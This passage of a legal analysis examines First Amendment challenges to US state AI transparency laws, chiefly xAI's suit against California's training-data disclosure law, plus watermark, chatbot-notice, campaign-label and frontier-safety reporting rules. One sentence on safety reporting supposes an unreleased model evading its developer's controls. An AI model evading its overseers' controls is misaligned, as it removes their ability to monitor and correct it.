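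| Purpose | How the datasets further the system's intended purpose; whether the developer cleaned or modified them, and why |

xAI, the developer of the chatbot Grok, asked a federal court in January 2026 to block the law. Unlike X Corp., it brought its First Amendment claim as an as-applied challenge. In *Plaintiff X.AI LLC’s Notice of Motion and Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2026), the company argued that AB 2013 compels particular content, just as the laws in *Riley*, *NIFLA* and *X Corp. v. Bonta* did, and so must face strict scrutiny.

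xAI also accused California of discriminating by viewpoint. The law exempts models made for network security, aircraft operations and national security, and xAI read this as a judgment that some ideas deserve more secrecy than others. It also quoted a legislative analysis describing data as "riddled with implicit and explicit biases", and concluded that the state wanted to change what AI models say by exposing their training data. Judge Jesus Bernal was not persuaded. He pointed out that the phrase came from the California Labor Federation, which had supported the bill, not from a legislator or the statute. The law does not regulate or censor any model because of its training data. The exemptions are also weak evidence of bias, since they depend on a model's purpose, not on any opinion it might express.

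xAI also argued that its choice of datasets was a trade secret, that publishing the details would give rivals a "roadmap", and that taking the secret without payment violated the Fifth Amendment's Takings Clause. It said consumers would gain nothing from the disclosure because they judge a model by how well it works, and that reports of test results, which it already publishes, help them more than a list of inputs.

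These claims are hard to reconcile. A summary detailed enough to let a competitor copy Grok would probably also be informative to a hospital or a publisher. xAI answered that only competitors have the expertise to use the information. But it also complained that the law was too vague for it to know whether a summary should run to 100 words or 100 pages. If 100 words are enough, the threat to its secrets is small. Bernal accepted that datasets could in principle be trade secrets, but he found that xAI had not identified its own specifically enough, according to PPC Land's *Court denies xAI's bid to block California AI training data law*. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) quotes his criticism that the company had resorted to "generalizations and hypotheticals".

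### Why Bernal treated the summaries as commercial speech

In March 2026 Bernal denied the injunction. He reasoned that AB 2013 gives people information for choosing between AI models, and he saw nothing political about a consumer wanting to know whether a model was trained on certain medical or scientific data. Some people may use the summaries to choose a model by the political slant they see in its sources, but he considered that only one of many possible uses. He therefore distinguished AB 2013 from AB 587, which had required platforms to report on subjects that are political by nature.

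He drew on the Ninth Circuit's 2025 decision in *Pharmaceutical Research and Manufacturers of America v. Stolfi*. That case concerned an Oregon law that requires drug manufacturers to report information to a state agency, which publishes it unless it is a trade secret. The Ninth Circuit held that such reports can be commercial speech even when a company would never make them voluntarily. Under that holding, it matters much less that xAI has no economic reason to publish its summaries.

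Bernal's emphasis on consumer choice still needs a limit. Smith had refused to treat information as commercial merely because it might affect a customer's decision. By that standard, the political affiliations of a company's managers would be commercial information. The distinction has to be that training data, unlike the managers' politics, are an ingredient of the product.

One item on the list is harder to fit into that distinction. A developer must say whether it cleaned its data and for what purpose. If it deleted duplicate web pages, the answer is a technical detail. But if it removed material it considered hateful or politically biased, an honest answer begins to resemble the reports in *X Corp. v. Bonta*, because it reveals a judgment about what counts as hateful or biased. AB 2013 is still easier to defend on this point than the law in that case, because the developer can describe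 its purpose in its own words and the state supplies no list of contested categories. A court could also strike down this item and leave the other eleven in force.

### Central Hudson and the "distinct possibility"

Having found the speech commercial, Bernal had to choose between the two tests for it. He wrote that he might be inclined to find the summaries factual, uncontroversial and not unduly burdensome, which would satisfy *Zauderer*. But the Supreme Court has rarely used that test outside cases about misleading advertising, and AB 2013 has nothing to do with advertising. He applied *Central Hudson* instead. (His order describes xAI as having proposed *Zauderer*, which is odd, since the lenient test would have hurt the company and its motion had argued for strict scrutiny.)

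The choice left xAI a chance of winning, because the state has more to prove under *Central Hudson*. Bernal found it hard to believe that no consumer could learn anything useful from the summaries. But evidence might show that they have little value for important decisions, or that the state could inform consumers with a less extensive rule. California might also fail to show an interest beyond satisfying curiosity. He therefore saw a "distinct possibility" that xAI would eventually win, but an injunction required a likelihood of success, which the evidence so far did not establish.

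Bernal's caution about *Zauderer* is hard to reconcile with the Ninth Circuit's 2019 decision on cell phone radiation, which held that the test also applies to disclosures that serve purposes other than preventing deception. That holding binds trial judges in California unless the Supreme Court has overruled it. If the Ninth Circuit applies *Zauderer* to AB 2013, the possibility he left open mostly disappears.

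### The appeal

On appeal, xAI repeats that the summaries propose no transaction and that it has no economic motive to publish them. It adds that *Stolfi* was about reports to a government agency, whereas AB 2013 requires disclosure directly to the public. Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (2026), a nonprofit that filed a brief for California with a coalition of 28 scholars and civil society groups, replies that Oregon published the drug companies' reports as well. It also says that xAI's argument about motive would apply equally to food labels, because no food company is eager to disclose saturated fat. The group compares the summaries to ingredient labels, and notes that xAI's lawyers drew the same comparison at the February hearing while defending the company's trade secrets. According to the group, xAI no longer argues that the required disclosures are nonfactual or controversial.

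That concession would be important under *Zauderer* if the court reads it the same way. The comparison with food labels is less exact than the group suggests. A shopper can act on the word "peanuts" without any training, but few users could say whether a chatbot trained on two billion web pages is a better choice than one trained on one billion. The comparison works better for the items on personal information and copyright, which people can understand without knowing how a model works.

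California argues in its brief that the law advances an important interest in transparency, according to Law360's *Calif. Tells 9th Circ. AI Disclosure Law Helps Consumers*. MLex's *AI researchers urge US appeals court to uphold California AI transparency Law* (2026) reports that two AI policy organizations and a group of researchers, writing in support of California, told the court that nobody can properly assess a model without basic information about its training data. They wrote that undisclosed data can conceal illegal material or "benchmark contamination", meaning that the training data included test questions and the model's scores therefore overstate its ability. This answers xAI's claim that consumers need only test results, since a buyer cannot interpret a score without knowing whether the test questions were in the training data.

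California's most telling support comes from the Knight First Amendment Institute, whose mission is to defend free speech. Its *Public Needs Greater Transparency Into How Generative AI Systems Are Built* argues that governments should have substantial leeway to require accurate information about commercial products. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that legal experts fear a broad ruling for xAI could also nullify other transparency requirements, including some that states have yet to pass.

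The Ninth Circuit heard argument on November 18, 2026, and had published no decision by November 28, according to Popular AI's *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?* (2026). AB 2013 remains enforceable against xAI in the meantime. The circuit has recently shown that it will block only part of a reporting law. That same month, it let California require reports of some greenhouse gas emissions but temporarily blocked others, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Pauses Some Calif. Climate Disclosure Requirements*.

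The Supreme Court may also take up *Stolfi*, the Oregon case. Law360's *Justices Seek Solicitor General's Views On Drug Pricing Law* reports that the Court has asked the federal government whether it should hear the drug industry's challenge. If the Court does so and rules for the manufacturers, California would lose its most useful precedent for treating an unwanted report as commercial speech. The state would then have to rely on the Ninth Circuit's older decisions about product warnings, which involve requirements less like those of AB 2013.

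## How the tests apply to watermarks, chatbot notices and safety reports

xAI's appeal over AB 2013 is the first constitutional challenge to a state AI transparency law to reach a federal appeals court, according to Swift (2026). Simpson (2026), in *xAI v. Bonta*, notes that the company also sued Colorado on April 9, 2026, to block that state's AI Act on constitutional grounds. No court has squarely ruled on whether a state may require watermarks in AI-made files, notices that a chatbot is a machine, or reports on the dangers of advanced models. Predictions about these laws have to rest on rulings about neighboring subjects, such as satire labels, health warnings and climate reports.

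### California's watermark law

The California Legislature's *California AI Transparency Act* (2024), or SB 942, covers anyone who produces a generative AI system that is publicly accessible in California and has more than a million monthly visitors or users. The provider must put a latent disclosure, a mark that people cannot readily perceive, into the images, video and audio its system creates. As far as feasible and reasonable, the mark must give the provider's name, the system's name and version, the time and date, and a unique identifier, and it must be extremely hard to remove. Morgan Lewis' *New California AI Disclosure Rules Become Operative* (2026) notes that AI-generated text needs no mark. The provider must also give users the option to add a manifest disclosure, a label that people can see or hear.

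Providers must also run a free detection tool. Anyone can upload a file or paste a link, and the tool shows whether the provider's system made or altered the content. It displays the data in the mark but must leave out personal information and anything reasonably traceable to a particular user. Each violation carries a $5,000 penalty, and each day it continues counts as a separate violation.

AB 853, signed in October 2025, delayed the start of the law and extended it to other companies.

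| Start | Who | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| August 2, 2026 | Large generative AI providers | Embed the latent mark, offer the visible label, run the detection tool |
| January 1, 2027 | Platforms with more than 2 million monthly users | Detect standard origin data in posts, show it to users, and not knowingly strip it out |
| January 1, 2027 | Sites that offer AI systems for download | Not knowingly offer a system that omits the required marks |
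| January 1, 2028 | Makers of cameras, phones and recorders | Embed a latent mark by default and give users a choice about it |

SB 1000, a bill pending in June 2026, would delete the visible-label requirement and the million-user threshold, according to Enterprise DNA (2026).

### Is a hidden mark speech, and whose?

Lower courts have protected computer code when it communicates ideas, and the Congressional Research Service notes that the Second Circuit considered a program's capacity for "conveying information to a human being". California could argue that a latent mark conveys nothing to people who look at a picture, and so works more like a serial number inside an appliance. That argument is harder to make under AB 853, which from 2027 requires large platforms to show users the name of the AI system that made a file. Because the hidden data will end up as a readable statement, a court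 would probably treat the mark as speech.

If the mark is the toolmaker's speech, the state has a good case. The name and version of a system are neutral facts about the company's own product, and they take up no space in the picture. The company's best reply is that the mark informs strangers who come across the picture later and may never buy anything from the company, while its customers already know that they used an AI system. A court that defined commercial speech by its connection to a transaction could find that connection weak.

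The user has a different objection. Someone might use an image generator to make a cartoon of a mayor and post it anonymously. The cartoon is political speech, and the Hawaii ruling on satire labels holds that a state may not make such a work carry a prescribed statement. But that ruling, like *Kohls*, concerned labels that interrupted the joke, and a latent mark doesn't change how the cartoon looks. In *Wooley v. Maynard* (1977), the Supreme Court held that New Hampshire could not punish a driver for covering the motto "Live Free or Die" on his license plate. He had not objected to the plate's number, and a mark that names a piece of software is much more like that number than like the motto.

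Anonymity is a more serious problem. The detection tool may not reveal who made the cartoon, but the mark contains a time and a unique identifier, and a provider that keeps logs might be able to match them to an account. If the mayor's lawyers obtained those logs, the mark would have helped them identify the cartoonist. The Supreme Court protected anonymous political leaflets in *McIntyre v. Ohio Elections Commission* (1995). California could reduce the danger by forbidding providers from keeping records that link identifiers to accounts, but investigators would then lose a way to trace fraud.

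The cartoonist may also have trouble establishing standing, because the law regulates only providers. The Congressional Research Service cites a Utah decision holding that individual users lacked standing to challenge a law regulating social media companies. A toolmaker could sue more easily, but its own interest in staying silent is weaker.

The rule for cameras gives challengers another argument. From 2028, camera makers must let users choose whether to include the mark, but users of large image generators have no such choice. Under strict scrutiny, California would have to explain why an off switch is not enough. It could reasonably answer that a photographer who wants to prove a picture is real will leave the mark on, whereas someone using AI to deceive people would turn it off. But that person can already switch to a small or unmarked system, so the law does less to prevent deception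 than its wording suggests.

The burden on large companies is modest, partly because many will have to mark files anyway under European Union rules. The California State Senate's *California's Landmark AI Transparency Law Took Effect August 1* (2026) quotes the chairs of a European working group, who describe those rules as aligned with California's. The latent mark therefore has a good chance of surviving a compelled speech challenge, at least as a requirement for commercial toolmakers.

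The display rule for platforms is less secure because platforms could challenge it under Section 230 as well as the First Amendment. A platform could argue that displaying origin data beside a user's post is like adding the labels that AB 2655 required, and that Section 230 overrides this rule too. California could reply that the platform only passes on what the file already contains and still makes its own decisions about the post itself.

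### Notices that a chatbot is an AI

California's companion chatbot law, SB 243, took effect in January 2026. If a reasonable person could mistake a companion chatbot for a human, its operator must tell users that it is an AI. If the operator knows a user is a minor, it must repeat the notice and suggest a break at least every three hours of continuous use.

A notice of this kind fits *Zauderer* well. It corrects a specific false belief about the company's service, much as Ohio required Zauderer to correct a false impression about his fees. The statement is short and undisputed, so it should pass even if courts limit the lenient test to preventing deception.

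The strongest objection to chatbot notices is that they can spoil fiction. If a chatbot is playing a detective in a story, a notice that the detective is software breaks the illusion, as a label spoils satire. The law largely avoids this problem for adults because it requires a notice only if a reasonable person would be fooled into thinking the chatbot is human. The periodic notices to minors have no such exception, but the state has a stronger reason to require them because they are meant to protect children.

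Disclosure rules for political bots are harder to defend. An older California law, SB 1001, prohibits using an undisclosed bot to deceive Californians in order to influence a vote. *Zauderer* would not apply to a volunteer's bot that argues for a ballot measure, because the bot isn't advertising anything. The state would have to argue that the law is narrow because it requires an intent to mislead people about the bot's identity.

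SB 243 also requires operators to state that companion chatbots may not be suitable for some minors. That statement makes a judgment about the product's effects, while "This is an AI" describes the product. The ruling on Colorado's social media notices to minors shows why the difference matters. Colorado required platforms to base the notices on peer-reviewed research or material from a state "resource bank". Judge William Martinez blocked the requirement. Calvert (2026) explains in *Compelling Platforms to Convey State-Sponsored Speech* that Martinez found the message noncommercial partly because platforms had no economic reason to convey it. The judge also treated the required information as opinion on a subject of continuing debate. Colorado appealed to the Tenth Circuit in December 2025.

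The Ninth Circuit's decision in the Oregon drug-price case undercuts Martinez's point about economic motive. His point about opinion is stronger. A state can find peer-reviewed articles on each side of many disputes, so finding some that support its conclusion does not make that conclusion uncontroversial. California's warning about chatbots is milder than Colorado's, since "may not be suitable for some minors" is hard to disprove. But a company could still object that the state is making it criticize its own product.

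### AB 2355 and campaign advertisements

AB 2355, which Newsom signed on the same day as the two deepfake laws in *Kohls*, requires political committees to label paid advertisements that contain realistic media made with AI, or media whose meaning AI has substantially changed. The label must include the words "Ad generated or substantially altered using artificial intelligence." California's campaign finance regulator enforces the rule.

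The state would ask the court to apply exacting scrutiny, as it did in *Kohls*. That test requires a disclosure rule to be substantially related to a sufficiently important government interest and narrowly tailored to it. Courts can apply the test generously. In *No on E v. Chiu* (2023), the Ninth Circuit allowed San Francisco to enforce a rule that some political advertisements name a committee's main donors and those donors' own donors.

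The strongest objection, which Mendez accepted in *Kohls*, is that an AI label, unlike a sponsor's name, changes how viewers interpret the work. Some viewers will take the label to mean the advertisement is false. If a committee uses AI to generate a realistic crowd behind a true statement about taxes, the label may lead viewers to doubt the statement as well as the crowd. A committee challenging AB 2355 could also cite the recent Montana ruling.

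AB 2355 is still easier to defend than AB 2839. It covers organizations that already put disclosures on their advertisements, it applies whether the fake helps or hurts a candidate, and it does not single out satire. If a court applies exacting scrutiny, the law has a fair chance of being upheld for ordinary campaign advertisements. A committee that produces an obvious parody would have a much better case against it.

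### What safety laws require

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act apply to developers of the most capable AI models. Sokhansanj and Arnold describe SB 53 as requiring developers to publish safety frameworks and disclose how they assess and reduce risks, and describe the RAISE Act as similar. Under SB 53, large developers must explain in their frameworks how they test for and guard against catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Developers must report serious safety incidents to the state within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York. SB 53 is already in force, and the RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027.

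Safety reporting duties require companies to disclose both facts and judgments. Whether a company has a framework, what the framework contains, and whether someone stole a model's weights (the numbers that determine how it works) are facts. How likely the model is to contribute to a catastrophe is a judgment. Two lines of Ninth Circuit cases suggest that whether courts uphold each duty could depend on this difference.

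### Reports on risks to children

In 2022 California passed a children's design code that required companies to write a report on each online service children were likely to use. The report had to address whether the service's design could expose children to "harmful, or potentially harmful" content, contacts or conduct. The company then had to plan how to reduce the risks before children used the service. In *NetChoice, LLC v. Bonta* (2024), the Ninth Circuit held that NetChoice, a trade association for internet companies, was likely to win its facial challenge to these duties. Sokhansanj and Arnold explain that the court applied strict scrutiny because the reports made companies give opinions about harmful content.

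Companies had to give those reports to the attorney general on request but did not have to publish them. Confidentiality alone therefore does not make a safety report requirement constitutional. But the decision was limited. The court lifted the injunction against several other parts of the law and sent the case back because the trial judge had not properly analyzed the facial challenge to them.

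SB 53 requires developers to assess dangerous capabilities, such as whether a model can help someone break into a power station, whereas a report on whether a video could harm a child requires a view about lawful speech. The difference is not complete, because some capability tests examine the text a model produces. But a company can measure whether instructions for an attack work without deciding whether anyone ought to read them.

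### The climate-reporting decision

The more recent precedent concerns two California climate laws. SB 253 requires companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue to report greenhouse gas emissions in three groups. Morrison Foerster's *Ninth Circuit Leaves Core California Emissions Disclosures in Place* (2026) gives the definitions:

- Scope 1 covers emissions from sources the company owns or controls.
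- Scope 2 covers emissions from the electricity, steam, heating and cooling it buys.
- Scope 3 covers other indirect emissions, such as those of its suppliers and customers.

SB 261 requires companies with more than $500 million in revenue to publish reports every two years on their financial risks from climate change. The Dispute Index's *California SB 253 and SB 261 climate disclosure ruling, Ninth Circuit* (2026) puts the number of companies at about 1,971 under SB 253 and 2,675 under SB 261.

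On November 9, 2026, a divided Ninth Circuit panel allowed Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting under SB 253 to continue but found Scope 3 reporting and all of SB 261 likely unconstitutional. According to WilmerHale's *Ninth Circuit Allows SB 253 Scope 1 and 2 Reporting to Proceed* (2026), the majority considered Scope 1 and 2 reports commercial speech because they give facts about a company's own operations and matter to investors. The majority compared them to "product warnings in capital markets". The Scope 1 and 2 requirements passed intermediate scrutiny, and the court did not decide whether *Zauderer* applied.

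The Scope 3 requirement failed because it concerned the conduct of other businesses, and the court found the estimates too unreliable and too remote from investment decisions. SB 261 failed because it made companies predict future laws, lawsuits and damage to their reputations, and say how climate change should influence their plans. The court thought this compelled them to answer a "speculative and contested policy question".

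The decision is preliminary, and the trial court must now decide whether the rest of SB 253 can stand without Scope 3. If it can't, the state could also lose the Scope 1 and Scope 2 reports. WilmerHale expected further review and calculated that a request for rehearing by a larger panel was due around November 23.

### Applying these rulings to AI safety

Suppose a developer tests whether its model helps novices carry out a dangerous laboratory procedure, and 30 of 100 succeed with the model's help and 20 of 100 without it. Those results are facts about the developer's own product, just as Scope 1 figures are facts about a company's own emissions. If the developer must also say whether the model creates a catastrophic risk, that statement is closer to an SB 261 report, because the developer has to predict how many people would misuse the model, what else they would need, and whether anyone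 would stop them.

The line between fact and opinion is not always clear. FBT Gibbons' *After Ninth Circuit's SB 261 Oral Argument* (2026) observed before the ruling that even a report with factual inputs requires companies to choose assumptions and time horizons. A developer also chooses which novices to test and what counts as success. But emissions accounting involves choices too, and the Ninth Circuit did not treat every choice of method as an opinion.

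Incident reports are probably the safest part of both laws, provided the state defines an incident by observable events. Requiring a developer to publish a framework is also defensible if the developer describes its existing tests and safeguards in its own words. But a developer that considers AI catastrophe far-fetched would have to write about a danger it does not believe in, under a heading the state chose, which resembles the complaint against AB 587. The definition of catastrophic risk helps the state somewhat because it is based on deaths, injuries and dollar losses rather than a political label.

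The state also has to connect the reports to commerce. A buyer may care about a model's safety, but SB 53 mainly protects bystanders who never use the product. After the climate decision, California could argue that incidents and test results matter to investors and business customers, but it would need evidence. The Ninth Circuit rejected one of the state's justifications for emissions reports, preventing misleading environmental claims, because the record did not support it.

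If a court applied strict scrutiny instead, the state's best argument would be that it cannot easily get the information elsewhere. Officials can estimate a factory's emissions from industry averages, but outsiders may have no way to know that an unreleased model evaded its developer's controls. However, Morrison Foerster reports that the climate panel's list of alternatives included regulating emissions directly. By the same reasoning, a state might have to mandate safety measures before it could ask companies to assess risks. Such mandates would burden speech less but could burden developers far more.

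Under current law, the compelled risk assessments are at serious risk of being struck down in the Ninth Circuit, while the duties to disclose facts have a good chance of surviving. New York may find its requirements easier to defend in the Second Circuit, which has been more willing to treat a company's policies as facts.

### The federal executive order

President Trump's executive order on state AI laws, signed on December 11, 2025, adopts a version of the compelled speech objection. It directs the Commerce Department to identify state laws that may violate the First Amendment by requiring AI developers or deployers to disclose or report information. It also creates a Justice Department task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The order cannot by itself suspend a state law or change the constitutional tests, so the Justice Department would still have to persuade a judge.

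The order also directs the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state laws. Sokhansanj and Arnold report that a bipartisan group of House members has proposed federal transparency rules for training data. Federal rules would still face the compelled speech objection, because the First Amendment also limits the federal government.

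### Drafting a law that can survive

Sokhansanj and Arnold advise legislators to ask for facts instead of judgments, to connect disclosures to AI products, and to avoid imposing the government's framing of disputed issues. The rulings support that advice, but following it makes some disclosures less informative. A requirement to publish test results is easier to defend than a requirement to give an opinion of the danger, but most readers cannot tell from test results whether they should worry. A legislature could leave the interpretation to a public agency or independent researchers, but they would need enough detail to interpret the results, and companies would then complain about trade secrets.

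Tying disclosures to the product also has a drawback, because it favors information for customers and investors over information for everyone else, and the people most at risk from a dangerous model may be neither. Sokhansanj and Arnold also suggest that judges may be warier of disclosures that make a product look harmful than of those that explain how it works. If they are right, judges will be most resistant to the disclosures that matter most for safety.

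A disclosure law is easier to defend in court if it burdens speakers little, but a label small enough to leave a video intact is easy to miss, and a latent watermark doesn't help viewers whose app does not display it. A law that applies evenly avoids the charge that the state has singled out satire or one side of a debate. But it also covers more people who were not deceiving anyone, and any of them could bring a sympathetic challenge.

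Legislators also need evidence that disclosure works. The Ninth Circuit credited studies that found emissions fell by about 7% to 8% under mandatory Scope 1 and Scope 2 reporting, but California had no comparable evidence for Scope 3. The first states to regulate AI safety reports face the same difficulty, because nobody can measure the effect of a reporting rule until companies somewhere have to follow it.
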